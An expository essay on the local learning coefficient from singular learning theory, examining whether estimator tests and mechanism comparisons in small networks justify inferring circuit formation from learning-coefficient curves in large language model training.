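# Whether tests on toy circuits justify reading learning-coefficient curves in frontier model training

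## What the learning coefficient is and what it is read to show

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly a neural network's task constrains its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since about 2000. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gave a practical way to estimate the coefficient in large networks, and AI safety researchers have since used such estimates to follow networks through training.

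Suppose a laboratory saves a copy of a large language model every thousand steps during training. An engineer estimates the learning coefficient for each copy and plots the results. The curve stays level for a time, climbs over a few thousand steps and levels off again. The engineer reports that the model formed a new internal mechanism during the climb, though nobody has examined the model's internals to look for one. The inference is based on experience with much smaller networks, in which such changes often coincided with the formation of a mechanism that researchers had identified by other means. It is an open question whether that experience justifies the engineer's conclusion.

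In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine describes estimates of the learning coefficient that jump at discrete moments in training "as a new piece of internal structure forms". He adds that the work has so far dealt with relatively small networks and that its validation is preliminary.

### Checkpoints, components and circuits

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many texts, so a higher loss means worse predictions. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters at one point in training.

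Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and usually an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Each head and each MLP block is one component. Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion parameters, has 144 components.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. When a text contains the token A followed by B, one attention head attaches to B the information that A came before it. If A appears again, a head in a later layer uses that information to find B and predict it again. Researchers confirm a circuit by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they remove a component's output or replace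 it with an uninformative value, and measure how much the prediction changes.

Assembling an account of a circuit is slow. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that people do it by hand, for one task and one checkpoint at a time, and that the result depends on which intervention they choose. A computer can estimate the learning coefficient automatically for every component at every checkpoint. The estimate alone does not identify the computation behind a change, but it might show when and where a mechanism formed, which someone monitoring how a model's capabilities grow would want to know.

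Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, set out an explicit procedure for reading a curve. They trained a small language model of about 3 million parameters, estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, and fitted a smooth line to the estimates. They marked a boundary wherever the slope of that line, taken against the logarithm of training time, came close enough to zero. The boundaries divided the run into five stages, and the team then looked for changes inside the network during each stage. The induction circuit formed in the third and fourth. A stage could be a period of rising or falling estimates, so the direction of a change has no fixed meaning in this procedure. The procedure also involves some judgement, because the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing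 and the threshold below which a slope counts as flat.

### The volume law

Let w stand for a complete setting of the parameters, and let w\* be a local minimum of the loss, a setting that no small adjustment improves. The loss in question is the average over all the data the network might meet, not only over the training sample. Write K(w) for the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the loss at w\*. Now choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the settings near w\* for which K(w) is less than ε. They fill a region of parameter space with some volume V(ε). Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions, this volume follows a fixed law as ε shrinks to zero:

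V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many changes to the parameters stay within even a strict tolerance.

In a model with one parameter and K = w², the condition w² < ε holds for w between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If a model has d parameters and each raises the loss quadratically and independently of the others, the region where K < ε is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. This is the fully constrained case that classical statistics assumes, and no model with d parameters has a higher coefficient. A fully constrained network with a million parameters would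 have a coefficient of 500,000.

Ji and colleagues use K = (u+v)² to show how a model falls short of that maximum. The loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The settings within the tolerance ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its length does not depend on ε, so its area is also proportional to ε^(1/2). The coefficient is therefore 1/2, whereas two fully constrained parameters would give 1.

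A parameter can also be in use but only loosely constrained. If K = w⁴, the valley has a very flat floor, and the interval within tolerance has length 2ε^(1/4), so the coefficient is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the interval for w² by a factor of 100, but the interval for w⁴ by a factor of only 10. In simple sums of this kind, each direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the rise is quartic, and nothing if the direction has no effect.

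When the loss is a product, such as K = a²b², an example in Levine's survey, it is at its minimum along both axes, and the region within tolerance is a cross-shaped band with area proportional to ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε). The coefficient is 1/2 again, but the multiplicity is 2. Real networks multiply parameters together across many layers, which is one reason their coefficients are hard to calculate.

The learning coefficient does not measure steepness. Hoogland and colleagues give the example K = ax² + by² + cz², for which the coefficient is 3/2 for any positive a, b and c. A valley can therefore become a thousand times steeper without changing its coefficient, which makes the common picture of a low coefficient as a "broad basin" misleading.

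The other concerns complexity, a word that researchers often use for the coefficient. The usage has a precise basis, because when m is 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when the tolerance halves. But the coefficient measures complexity relative to one way of parameterizing the model. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that blends a simple function, such as the identity, with a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. The simple function has weight w⁸ and the complicated one has weight 1 − w⁸. At w = 1 the model computes the simple function and the coefficient is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table and the coefficient is only 1/16. They regard the example as contrived, since the parameters of a real network seem to work more like source code than a control that blends two functions. They think it possible that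 in neural networks the coefficient tends to be higher when the function is more complicated, but this remains a conjecture. The definition does not guarantee that a network whose coefficient has risen is computing a more complicated function.

### The estimator

Mathematicians can use algebraic geometry to derive λ exactly for some models, but nobody knows how to do this for a transformer. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by disturbing the parameters around a checkpoint in a controlled way and recording how much the loss rises.

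They begin by defining a probability distribution over parameter settings near the checkpoint w\*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖² )

L(w) is the average loss on n training examples. The first term in the exponent makes high-loss settings improbable, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly. The second term makes distant settings improbable, and its weight γ is the localization strength. Statisticians call such a distribution a localized, tempered posterior. It is a posterior because it ranks parameters using data, and it is tempered because β adjusts the data's influence.

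The next step is to draw settings from this distribution. The usual method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which closely resembles ordinary training. Starting from the checkpoint, the sampler takes a step that lowers the loss on a small random batch of data, adds a pull back towards the checkpoint and a dose of random noise, and repeats. The settings along this path serve as the draws. The estimate is then

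estimate = nβ · (average loss over the draws − loss at the checkpoint)

The simple cases show why the factor nβ belongs there. Suppose the localization is weak enough to ignore. Under a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ·w²), the average value of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With w⁴ in place of w², the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. A direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the result. So the procedure recovers the exponents of the volume law from an average that a computer can calculate.

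In practice the result depends on the settings. Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n, based on a theorem of Watanabe's. Hoogland and colleagues found it easier to sample at a higher temperature and replaced n/log n with m/log m, where m (here not the multiplicity) is the number of examples in a batch. The original factor would be about 72,000 for a million examples, while theirs is about 22 for batches of 100. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) likens the inverse temperature to a dial that sets the resolution of the measurement.

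The other settings can make an estimate unusable. If the sampler's steps are too large, the numbers diverge, and if they are too small, the estimate does not settle before sampling ends. If the localization is too weak, the sampler can move to parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the estimate may turn negative. Estimation also takes considerable compute. For the 3-million-parameter model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the whole training run.

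An estimate for the whole model cannot show which part of it has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced two refinements in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The weight-refined coefficient holds every parameter fixed except those of one component, such as a single attention head, and applies the volume law to the free parameters. The data-refined coefficient keeps all the parameters free but measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Combining the two measures how tightly code alone constrains a given head. The estimator barely changes, since the sampler just moves only the chosen parameters and takes its batches from the chosen data.

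### Three links in the inference

Inferring a new mechanism from a rising curve in a large model depends on three claims. The first, estimation, is that the sampler returns the learning coefficient, or at least a quantity that changes with it. The second, correspondence, is that changes in the coefficient mark changes in mechanism. The third, transfer, is that the first two still hold in models far larger than those in which anyone has checked them.

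Evidence for one link does not establish the others. An estimator could return the exact coefficient in every network while the coefficient changes for reasons unrelated to circuits. The estimates could also all be wrong in absolute terms but still jump whenever a circuit forms. Even if the sampler works and the coefficient tracks circuit formation at 3 million parameters, either could fail at 100 billion.

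To test any of this, researchers need ground truth, meaning knowledge obtained without using the estimate under test. The ground truth differs from link to link, and for estimation it is the exact value of the coefficient, which is known for few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the main families for which mathematicians have derived it. The list includes mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, but not transformers. The paper also notes that no theorem guarantees that SGLD converges when used to estimate the coefficient. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with the exact values for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. These were the most realistic networks for which they could make the comparison. They wrote that their estimates for ResNet18,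 an image classifier, "cannot be calibrated", since nobody knows the true values.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the estimator's inventors, was asked about the method's reach in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said of its accuracy in language models, "We have basically no idea about that." The coefficient is also mathematically defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is seldom at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training, and they leave the explanation as an open problem.

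Reading a learning-coefficient curve does not require exact values, because the reading relies on changes. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but they have some confidence in the order, so a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true coefficient too. Murfet likewise told AXRP that the changes deserve more trust than the absolute values. Relying on changes is reasonable, but it assumes that the sampler's error stays roughly constant from checkpoint to checkpoint. An error that drifts during training would make the curve rise or fall even if the true coefficient stayed the same.

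The ground truth for correspondence is a circuit that researchers have established by intervention, and the point in training at which it formed. The link has to hold in both directions. If the coefficient also moves when no mechanism changes, the curve will sometimes suggest changes that didn't happen, and if mechanisms can form without moving it, a flat curve doesn't show that none formed. A match counts for more when the researchers identified the circuit before they looked at the curve, because they can plot many quantities for a network and some will change in almost any interval. They also have to rule out the Fisher information, which measures how steeply the predictions change in each parameter direction, as the explanation for a match. Ji and colleagues observe that near a trained network any estimate of the coefficient is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections. If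 the Fisher information alone accounts for a match, the match is evidence for a simpler and older measure of how much parameters matter, to which singular learning theory has added nothing.

One reason to doubt that results from small models transfer to large ones is that a large model learns many things at once. Murfet gives the example of a model that keeps memorizing the names of US presidents while an unrelated structure forms elsewhere in it. The loss then never reaches a clean plateau, and a learning-coefficient curve for the whole model may not show one either. The refined coefficients partly address this because they can isolate one component or one kind of data, but the analyst must choose which one to examine. In the same interview, Murfet reported that preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, with 160 million parameters, showed stages broadly similar to those in a 3-million-parameter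 model, but said the relevance of the whole picture to very large models was still unclear.

Timaeus, a research group founded in October 2023, applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and two of the estimator's developers worked there. In its review of 2024, the group counted its studies of small models as validating the theory within the science of deep learning, but wrote that this "does not yet establish" whether the techniques will scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Part of the difficulty is engineering, and the group reported progress in running the sampler on larger models. The harder part is finding a ground truth to check the geometry against. In late 2026, Ji and colleagues still named the lack of any independently identified mechanism as the first obstacle to testing the correspondence in a pretrained language model.

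## What the theory guarantees, and tests against exactly known coefficients

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings, and reweights every setting by how well it predicts the data. The result is called the posterior. Laboratories train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting to reduce the loss. Watanabe's theorems therefore apply to a learning-coefficient curve only to the extent that their conditions also hold for gradient descent.

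### The free energy formula

The central theorem concerns the free energy, a measure of how poorly a model accounts for n training examples when one averages over its parameters. With L_n(w) for the average loss on those examples and φ(w) for the prior, it is

F = −log ∫ exp(−n · L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Watanabe proved that, as n grows,

F ≈ n · L_n(w₀) + λ · log n − (m−1) · log log n

Here w₀ is a parameter setting with the lowest attainable loss, λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity from the volume law, and the logarithms are natural. In a fully constrained model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes models for their number of parameters.

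*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also gives a local form of the formula. If the integral covers only a small ball around a local minimum w\*, the free energy F of that ball is n · L_n(w\*) + λ(w\*) · log n, up to terms of order log log n. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), so a region with higher loss can still be more probable if its coefficient is low enough. Suppose region A has a coefficient 10 lower than region B, but a loss 0.001 higher. With 10,000 examples, A's higher loss adds 10 to its free energy relative to B's and its lower coefficient subtracts 92, so A is more probable. With a million examples, the loss adds 1,000 and the coefficient subtracts 138, so B is more probable. The switch comes at about 117,000 examples. This switch is a theoretical model of the jumps in a learning-coefficient curve, in which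 a learner moves from a cruder solution to a better and more tightly constrained one. But the switch in the formula happens as the number of examples grows, whereas the horizontal axis of the curve is training time.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) lists the theorem's technical conditions. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, and the loss must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. All the best parameter settings must also make the same predictions. This last condition holds automatically if some setting reproduces the source of the data exactly, as in all of Furman and Lau's experiments. No one expects a transformer to reproduce the source of internet text exactly, so for language models the condition is an assumption.

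None of these conditions restricts the size of the model, so the volume law and the free energy formula apply to models with ten parameters or a hundred billion. Some defenders of the method therefore think tests on small networks count for more than they otherwise would. But the theorem describes a fixed model as the amount of data grows without limit, and it doesn't specify how many examples are needed before the leading terms dominate. Murfet has called it an open question whether this limit is informative for language models trained on realistic amounts of text.

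The Bayesian condition fails for gradient descent, although it may hold approximately late in training. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous medium whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient. They derive a local steady state in which the probability of a parameter setting falls exponentially with its loss. This is a Bayesian posterior, up to a change of temperature and an adjustment for how easily gradient descent can reach each region. The derivation assumes large batches and leaves out early training. It also assumes the coefficient is roughly constant across the region, which they say tends to be true away from phase transitions. The argument is therefore weakest during the climbs and drops in the coefficient that people read as a mechanism forming.

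A small experiment on whether free energy governs the timing of such transitions gave mixed results. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Of them, 168 grokked, meaning that they memorized the training examples first and learned to handle unseen ones later. The delay between the two varied with the change in estimated free energy in the direction Lakkapragada had predicted, but the fit explained little of the variation. In a second toy model, the direction of the relationship depended on the rule for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada called that result inconclusive.

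### Checkpoints away from a minimum

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates a theorem about the estimator itself. In the limit of many examples, the estimate is correct on average if the inverse temperature β is proportional to 1/log n, where n is the number of examples, and the checkpoint is a local minimum. The draws must also come from a bounded neighbourhood that contains no setting with lower loss and no equally good setting with a lower coefficient.

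Practice departs from the theory even at a minimum. The pull towards the checkpoint discourages distant settings but doesn't exclude them, and SGLD may not sample from the intended distribution. Existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast for these proofs to apply. An earlier theorem shows that the basic version of the algorithm diverges for such gradients. SGLD still gives good local measurements in these networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland describe explaining this success as an open theoretical problem.

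Mid-training checkpoints are usually on a slope, which causes a more serious problem than sampling error. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate for a perfectly straight slope with gradient g. The sampler drifts downhill, so the average loss of its draws falls below the checkpoint's. The resulting estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which depends only on the steepness of the slope and the sampler's settings.

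A curved valley gives a similar result. Ji and colleagues take the loss ½(u−b)² and place the checkpoint at u = 0, a distance b from the bottom. The coefficient at the bottom is 1/2. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, their formula gives an estimate of 0.495 when b is 0, about 0 when b is 0.1, and about −1.5 when b is 0.2. If a network moved from b = 0.2 to the bottom, its curve would rise by about 2, even though the valley's shape had not changed.

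Cai uses the variance of the loss among the draws instead of its average, so the estimate doesn't need the checkpoint's loss as a reference. Imai proposed this approach in 2019. On a straight slope this version is positive where the standard one is negative, so the slope still affects it. It also introduces a new error, because the sampler evaluates the loss on small batches and the noise from the choice of batch inflates the variance. Cai evaluated each draw on several batches and subtracted the noise. In five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, this correction changed the direction of the curve late in training. The uncorrected curve fell between the 40th and the 100th pass through the data, while the corrected curve went through a trough and then rebounded. At the 40th pass, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

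### What the coefficient has to do with mechanism

No one has proved that a change in the coefficient is a change in a circuit. The nearest result is a proposition by Ji and colleagues about a single component. They displace the component's parameters by u and record the changes in the log-odds of the model's outputs over a fixed set of inputs and interventions. The response map is the function from u to this list of changes. Its rank is the number of independent ways small displacements can alter the outputs. If the rank is a constant ρ near u = 0, the component's coefficient is ρ/2.

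In a short proof, Ji and colleagues measure loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old. For small displacements, this divergence lies between two fixed multiples of the squared length of the response. Where the rank is constant, coordinates can be chosen so that ρ of them change the outputs and the rest have no effect. The loss then behaves like a sum of ρ squares, each of which adds 1/2 to the coefficient. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss, however much training remains, because the loss compares predictions with the checkpoint's own. The result therefore describes how the network's current behaviour depends on its parameters, not how well that behaviour fits the data.

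The coefficient counts constraints, so one circuit could replace another that imposes the same number without changing the coefficient. Ji and colleagues also give examples in which the coefficient does not correspond to the effect of an intervention.

In one example, a model outputs a number with mean sθ and unit variance, and training has set θ to 1. The loss is ½s²(θ−1)², so the coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.00005 if s is 0.01 and 50 if s is 10. The effect of removing a component can therefore grow a millionfold while its coefficient stays the same.

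In another example, two redundant parts, a and b, both equal 1, and the output is a + b − ab. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Ablating one part at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. The coefficient of each part alone is also zero, because changing one while the other stays at 1 has no effect. The coefficient is nonzero only for the pair, where it is 1/2. Real transformers contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher removes the head they duplicate, so per-component curves could miss such a mechanism.

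The constant-rank requirement also matters in practice. The loss (y + x²)² has a joint coefficient of 1/2. Computing the weight-refined coefficient involves freezing every parameter outside the chosen component. Freezing y at zero in this way changes the loss to x⁴ and the coefficient to 1/4. The rank at the checkpoint is then zero, which would wrongly suggest a coefficient of zero.

### What an estimate counts at a finite temperature

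The proposition concerns the limit of ever stricter tolerance. An actual estimate uses a finite inverse temperature and a finite localization strength, and for a quadratic loss one can calculate exactly what it returns. Write τ for nβ and r² for 1/γ, so that r is the typical distance the sampler may wander when the loss does not restrain it. Take one direction in which the loss is ½μu², where the curvature μ is an eigenvalue of the Fisher information. The sampler draws u from

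p(u) ∝ exp( −½τμu² − u²/(2r²) )

This is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance r²/(1 + τr²μ). The average loss is half of μ times that variance, and multiplying by τ gives the estimate for the direction. Independent directions add, so the whole estimate is

½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

A direction adds nearly 1/2 if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²), exactly 1/4 if its curvature equals 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if its curvature is far below that. The sum over all directions is half of what the physicist David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in 1992. The contributions of three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 are as follows.

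| τr² | From μ = 1 | From μ = 0.01 | From μ = 0.0001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.25 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.50 |

The coefficient is 1.5 in every row, and the estimate reaches it only when the threshold is below the smallest curvature. A range of settings would give nearly the same estimate if a wide gap separated the curvatures into two groups, but Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B.

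The same arithmetic applies when the settings stay fixed and the network changes. If training multiplies all three curvatures by 100 while τr² remains at 100, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 1.25, although the coefficient stays the same and the network uses no new direction. When every curvature is far below the threshold, the formula reduces to ½τr² times the sum of the curvatures. The estimate is then proportional to the trace of the Fisher information and provides no information beyond that trace.

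The estimate can converge even more slowly when the loss is not quadratic. Ji and colleagues give the leading correction for a multiplicity m as −(m−1)/log τ. For the loss u²v², which has a coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2, this puts the estimate near 0.39 at τ = 10,000. τ would have to be about 10⁴³ for the estimate to come within 0.01 of the coefficient.

### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who has worked on generalization in neural networks, raised a broader objection, that the theory does not explain why large networks do well on unseen data. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's average prediction error exceeds the lowest attainable error by about λ/n. Skalse argues that this result is relative to the model's own implicit biases. It guarantees that the learner will favour solutions with a low coefficient, but not that those solutions are simple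 or resemble patterns that occur in the world.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. After one observation, y = 1 at x = 1, both the constant 1 and x⁴ fit the data. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because it leaves the most parameters free to vary, and that the learner will prefer it to the more plausible constant.

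The details of the example don't quite work. If the data determine the whole polynomial, each of its five terms adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, whether the product has to equal one or zero. Both solutions therefore have a coefficient of 5/2, and x⁴ differs only in having a higher multiplicity, which favors it far more weakly than a lower coefficient would. But the earlier example of a model that blends a simple function with a lookup table makes the same point without this flaw. Lakkapragada mentions an informal experiment with a similar result, in which a wide network that had memorized a sinusoidal regression task had a lower estimated coefficient than a linear model that generalized.

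Murfet accepted most of this. He replied that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a given model, and was never a measure of a function's intrinsic complexity. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. He agrees that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, though it reduces that question to why their coefficients are low on such data. Other defenders argued that the polynomial is unrepresentative because its redundancies are the same at every parameter setting, whereas in a neural network simpler functions bring extra redundancies. For instance, when two adjacent straight pieces of a network's output line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the output. Skalse granted that this is probably true of neural networks, and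 also expects the theory to be useful for studying phase transitions.

The two sides thus agree on the mathematics. The objection does not rule out reading learning-coefficient curves, because doing so does not require the theory to explain generalization. But an engineer who sees the coefficient rise cannot infer from the theory that the network will behave differently on new inputs. Any such link is an empirical regularity of neural networks and needs evidence from them.

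### Deep linear networks

Researchers can test the estimator's accuracy wherever the exact learning coefficient is known. For nonlinear networks, mathematicians mostly have only upper bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier bound was far above the known value in some cases, and derives a new one that matches known values when the network has a single input.

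Deep linear networks are the main exception. Such a network only multiplies matrices, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its parameters are redundant because, in a product of two matrices W₂W₁, replacing W₂ with W₂G and W₁ with G⁻¹W₁ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Deeper networks have more redundancies of this kind. In 2024 Aoyagi published an exact formula for the resulting learning coefficient in terms of the layer widths and the rank of the whole product.

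Furman and Lau compared estimates with the values this formula gives for many randomly generated networks, the largest with 100 million parameters. They drew the depth, widths and weights at random, lowered the rank of about half the matrices, and generated data from the network itself so that the checkpoint was an exact minimum. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across several orders of magnitude, and also did so when Furman and Lau trained networks by gradient descent and took the estimates at the end of training.

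Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best settings, but Furman and Lau measured the coefficient at one setting chosen at random. They expected the two values to be close but could not be certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by constructing settings whose local coefficients they could calculate, with different degrees of redundancy inside the same network. They compared five sampling algorithms on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that scales each parameter's steps according to the size of its recent gradients.

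Furman and Lau specify that the estimator must be "properly tuned", and they write that known values gave them strong feedback on their procedure. That feedback is unavailable for transformers, whose true coefficients are unknown. They recommend instead using a diagnostic from an older sampling method, which indicates numerical error without requiring the true value.

They also followed linear networks through training. Starting from small weights, such a network learns in steps. At each step it moves from one saddle point of the loss to the next, which raises the rank of the matrix it computes. A slightly modified version of the estimate rose promptly at every step. Here a change in the curve marks a known change in structure, at points that are not minima. But rank is a simple kind of structure, and the loss curve already shows the same steps.

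For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could only compare one sampler with another. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses all the data at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. This agreement rules out batch noise as a serious problem in that network. Both estimates used the same formula at the same temperature, so a shortfall caused by finite temperature would have affected them equally.

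### Modular addition, low-rank networks and polynomials

Other tests compare estimates with predicted values and find larger discrepancies. In 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p, work that Lakkapragada's scaling experiments later built on. Their theoretical argument for an idealized network gave a coefficient of at least 4p. The estimates grew almost linearly with p, as predicted, but were about 8p. The factor of two might come from the estimator, or from the prediction, which assumed one circuit for the task when every trained network had learned at least four. For networks that memorized a random table instead, the estimates grew with p², roughly in step with the number of memorized entries, up to p = 25. At p = 53, the addition networks had learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of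 one another, so the estimates did not distinguish networks by their number of circuits.

Lakkapragada's test on low-rank networks has a firmer theoretical value. Each network is a product of two matrices, with 100 inputs, a layer of r units and 100 outputs. It has 200r parameters, of which r² are redundant because of the matrix G, so the coefficient is half of 200r − r², or −0.5r² + 100r. Lakkapragada estimated it for 20 values of r and fitted a curve with the leading terms −0.429r² + 87.3r. These terms give about 830 at r = 10, where theory gives 950, and about 4,440 at r = 100, where theory gives 5,000. The estimates are 11 to 13% too low across the range. An error this uniform preserves the order of the networks and the shape of the curve, as one would hope if only changes in the coefficient matter.

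Polynomial regression gave a different kind of error. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree d, up to about 1,000, to 500 data points from an interval around zero. Every coefficient of a polynomial affects its values, so the model is fully constrained and its learning coefficient should be about d/2. The estimates were lower than this, and they fell further as the interval narrowed. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the cause cannot be the one Lakkapragada gives, that different polynomials can coincide on a restricted interval and so make some parameters redundant.

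The finite-temperature formula explains this better. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the average of the square of x²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the parameter that multiplies x²⁰ has a curvature of about that size. In theory this parameter adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, but its contribution would be undetectable at any practical temperature. On the interval from −1 to 1 the same average is about 0.02, which fits the finding that wider intervals gave higher estimates. Also, 500 data points cannot constrain more than 500 of the parameters, however long the sampler runs.

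The estimator was accurate for linear networks with 100 million parameters but inaccurate for polynomial models with a thousand or fewer, so the number of parameters does not by itself determine how hard estimation is. Accuracy depended on how many directions had curvatures too small to detect with the chosen settings. The linear networks were large but otherwise favourable: the data came from a network of the same kind, the checkpoints were at or near minima, and exact answers were available to guide the tuning. A frontier model in mid-training has none of these advantages. The tests are therefore good evidence that size alone does not make the sampler fail, but they give little information about the effects of the nonlinearity, slopes and wide spread of curvatures in a large language model. Reading a curve requires only that the error be roughly constant, as it was for the low-rank networks.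 But the quadratic formula implies that the shortfall changes whenever training changes the curvatures, and a curve of estimates alone does not show whether that has happened.

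## Tests in small networks whose mechanisms are known

Researchers have compared the learning-coefficient curve with independently known changes in small networks, which range from 18 to about 3 million parameters. In some tests they predicted the match, and in others they found it only after seeing the curve. The tests also differ in the number of training runs, which matters because two runs of the same network can learn different things.

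### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

The smallest of these networks is a toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Superposition is the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. The output is

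ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of six inputs, W is a 2 × 6 matrix, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W represents one of the six inputs and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, so a drawing of all six shows most of what the network has learned.

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has no slope in any direction, and derived the exact learning coefficients of several. At the hexagon, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the data constrain 17 of the 18 parameters and the coefficient is 8.5. At the pentagon, the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth. The sixth arrow and its bias can vary within limits without effect, which frees three more parameters and lowers the coefficient to 7. In a variant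 of the pentagon, the sixth bias is 1/12, the average value of the sixth input. This constrains the three parameters again and brings the coefficient back to 8.5. The loss is 0.0687 at the pentagon, 0.0618 at the variant and 0.0482 at the hexagon.

With these values, the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. To test this, Chen and colleagues drew parameter settings from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and counted the corners of each polygon. The hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 examples. The prediction was quantitative and came from exact coefficients, but it concerned Bayesian learning and did not involve gradient descent or the estimator.

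Chen and colleagues started one set of gradient descent runs near a four-cornered configuration, so that the network would pass through several critical points. They started another 400 runs from parameters drawn from the posterior for 100 examples. The runs spent long periods on plateaus whose losses matched those of the known configurations, and the loss dropped suddenly between plateaus. Configurations with lower loss had higher estimated learning coefficients. In one observed transition, from the pentagon to its variant, the exact coefficient also rises. The estimates for the least constrained configurations were negative because the sampler's settings did not suit them, but the order was still correct.

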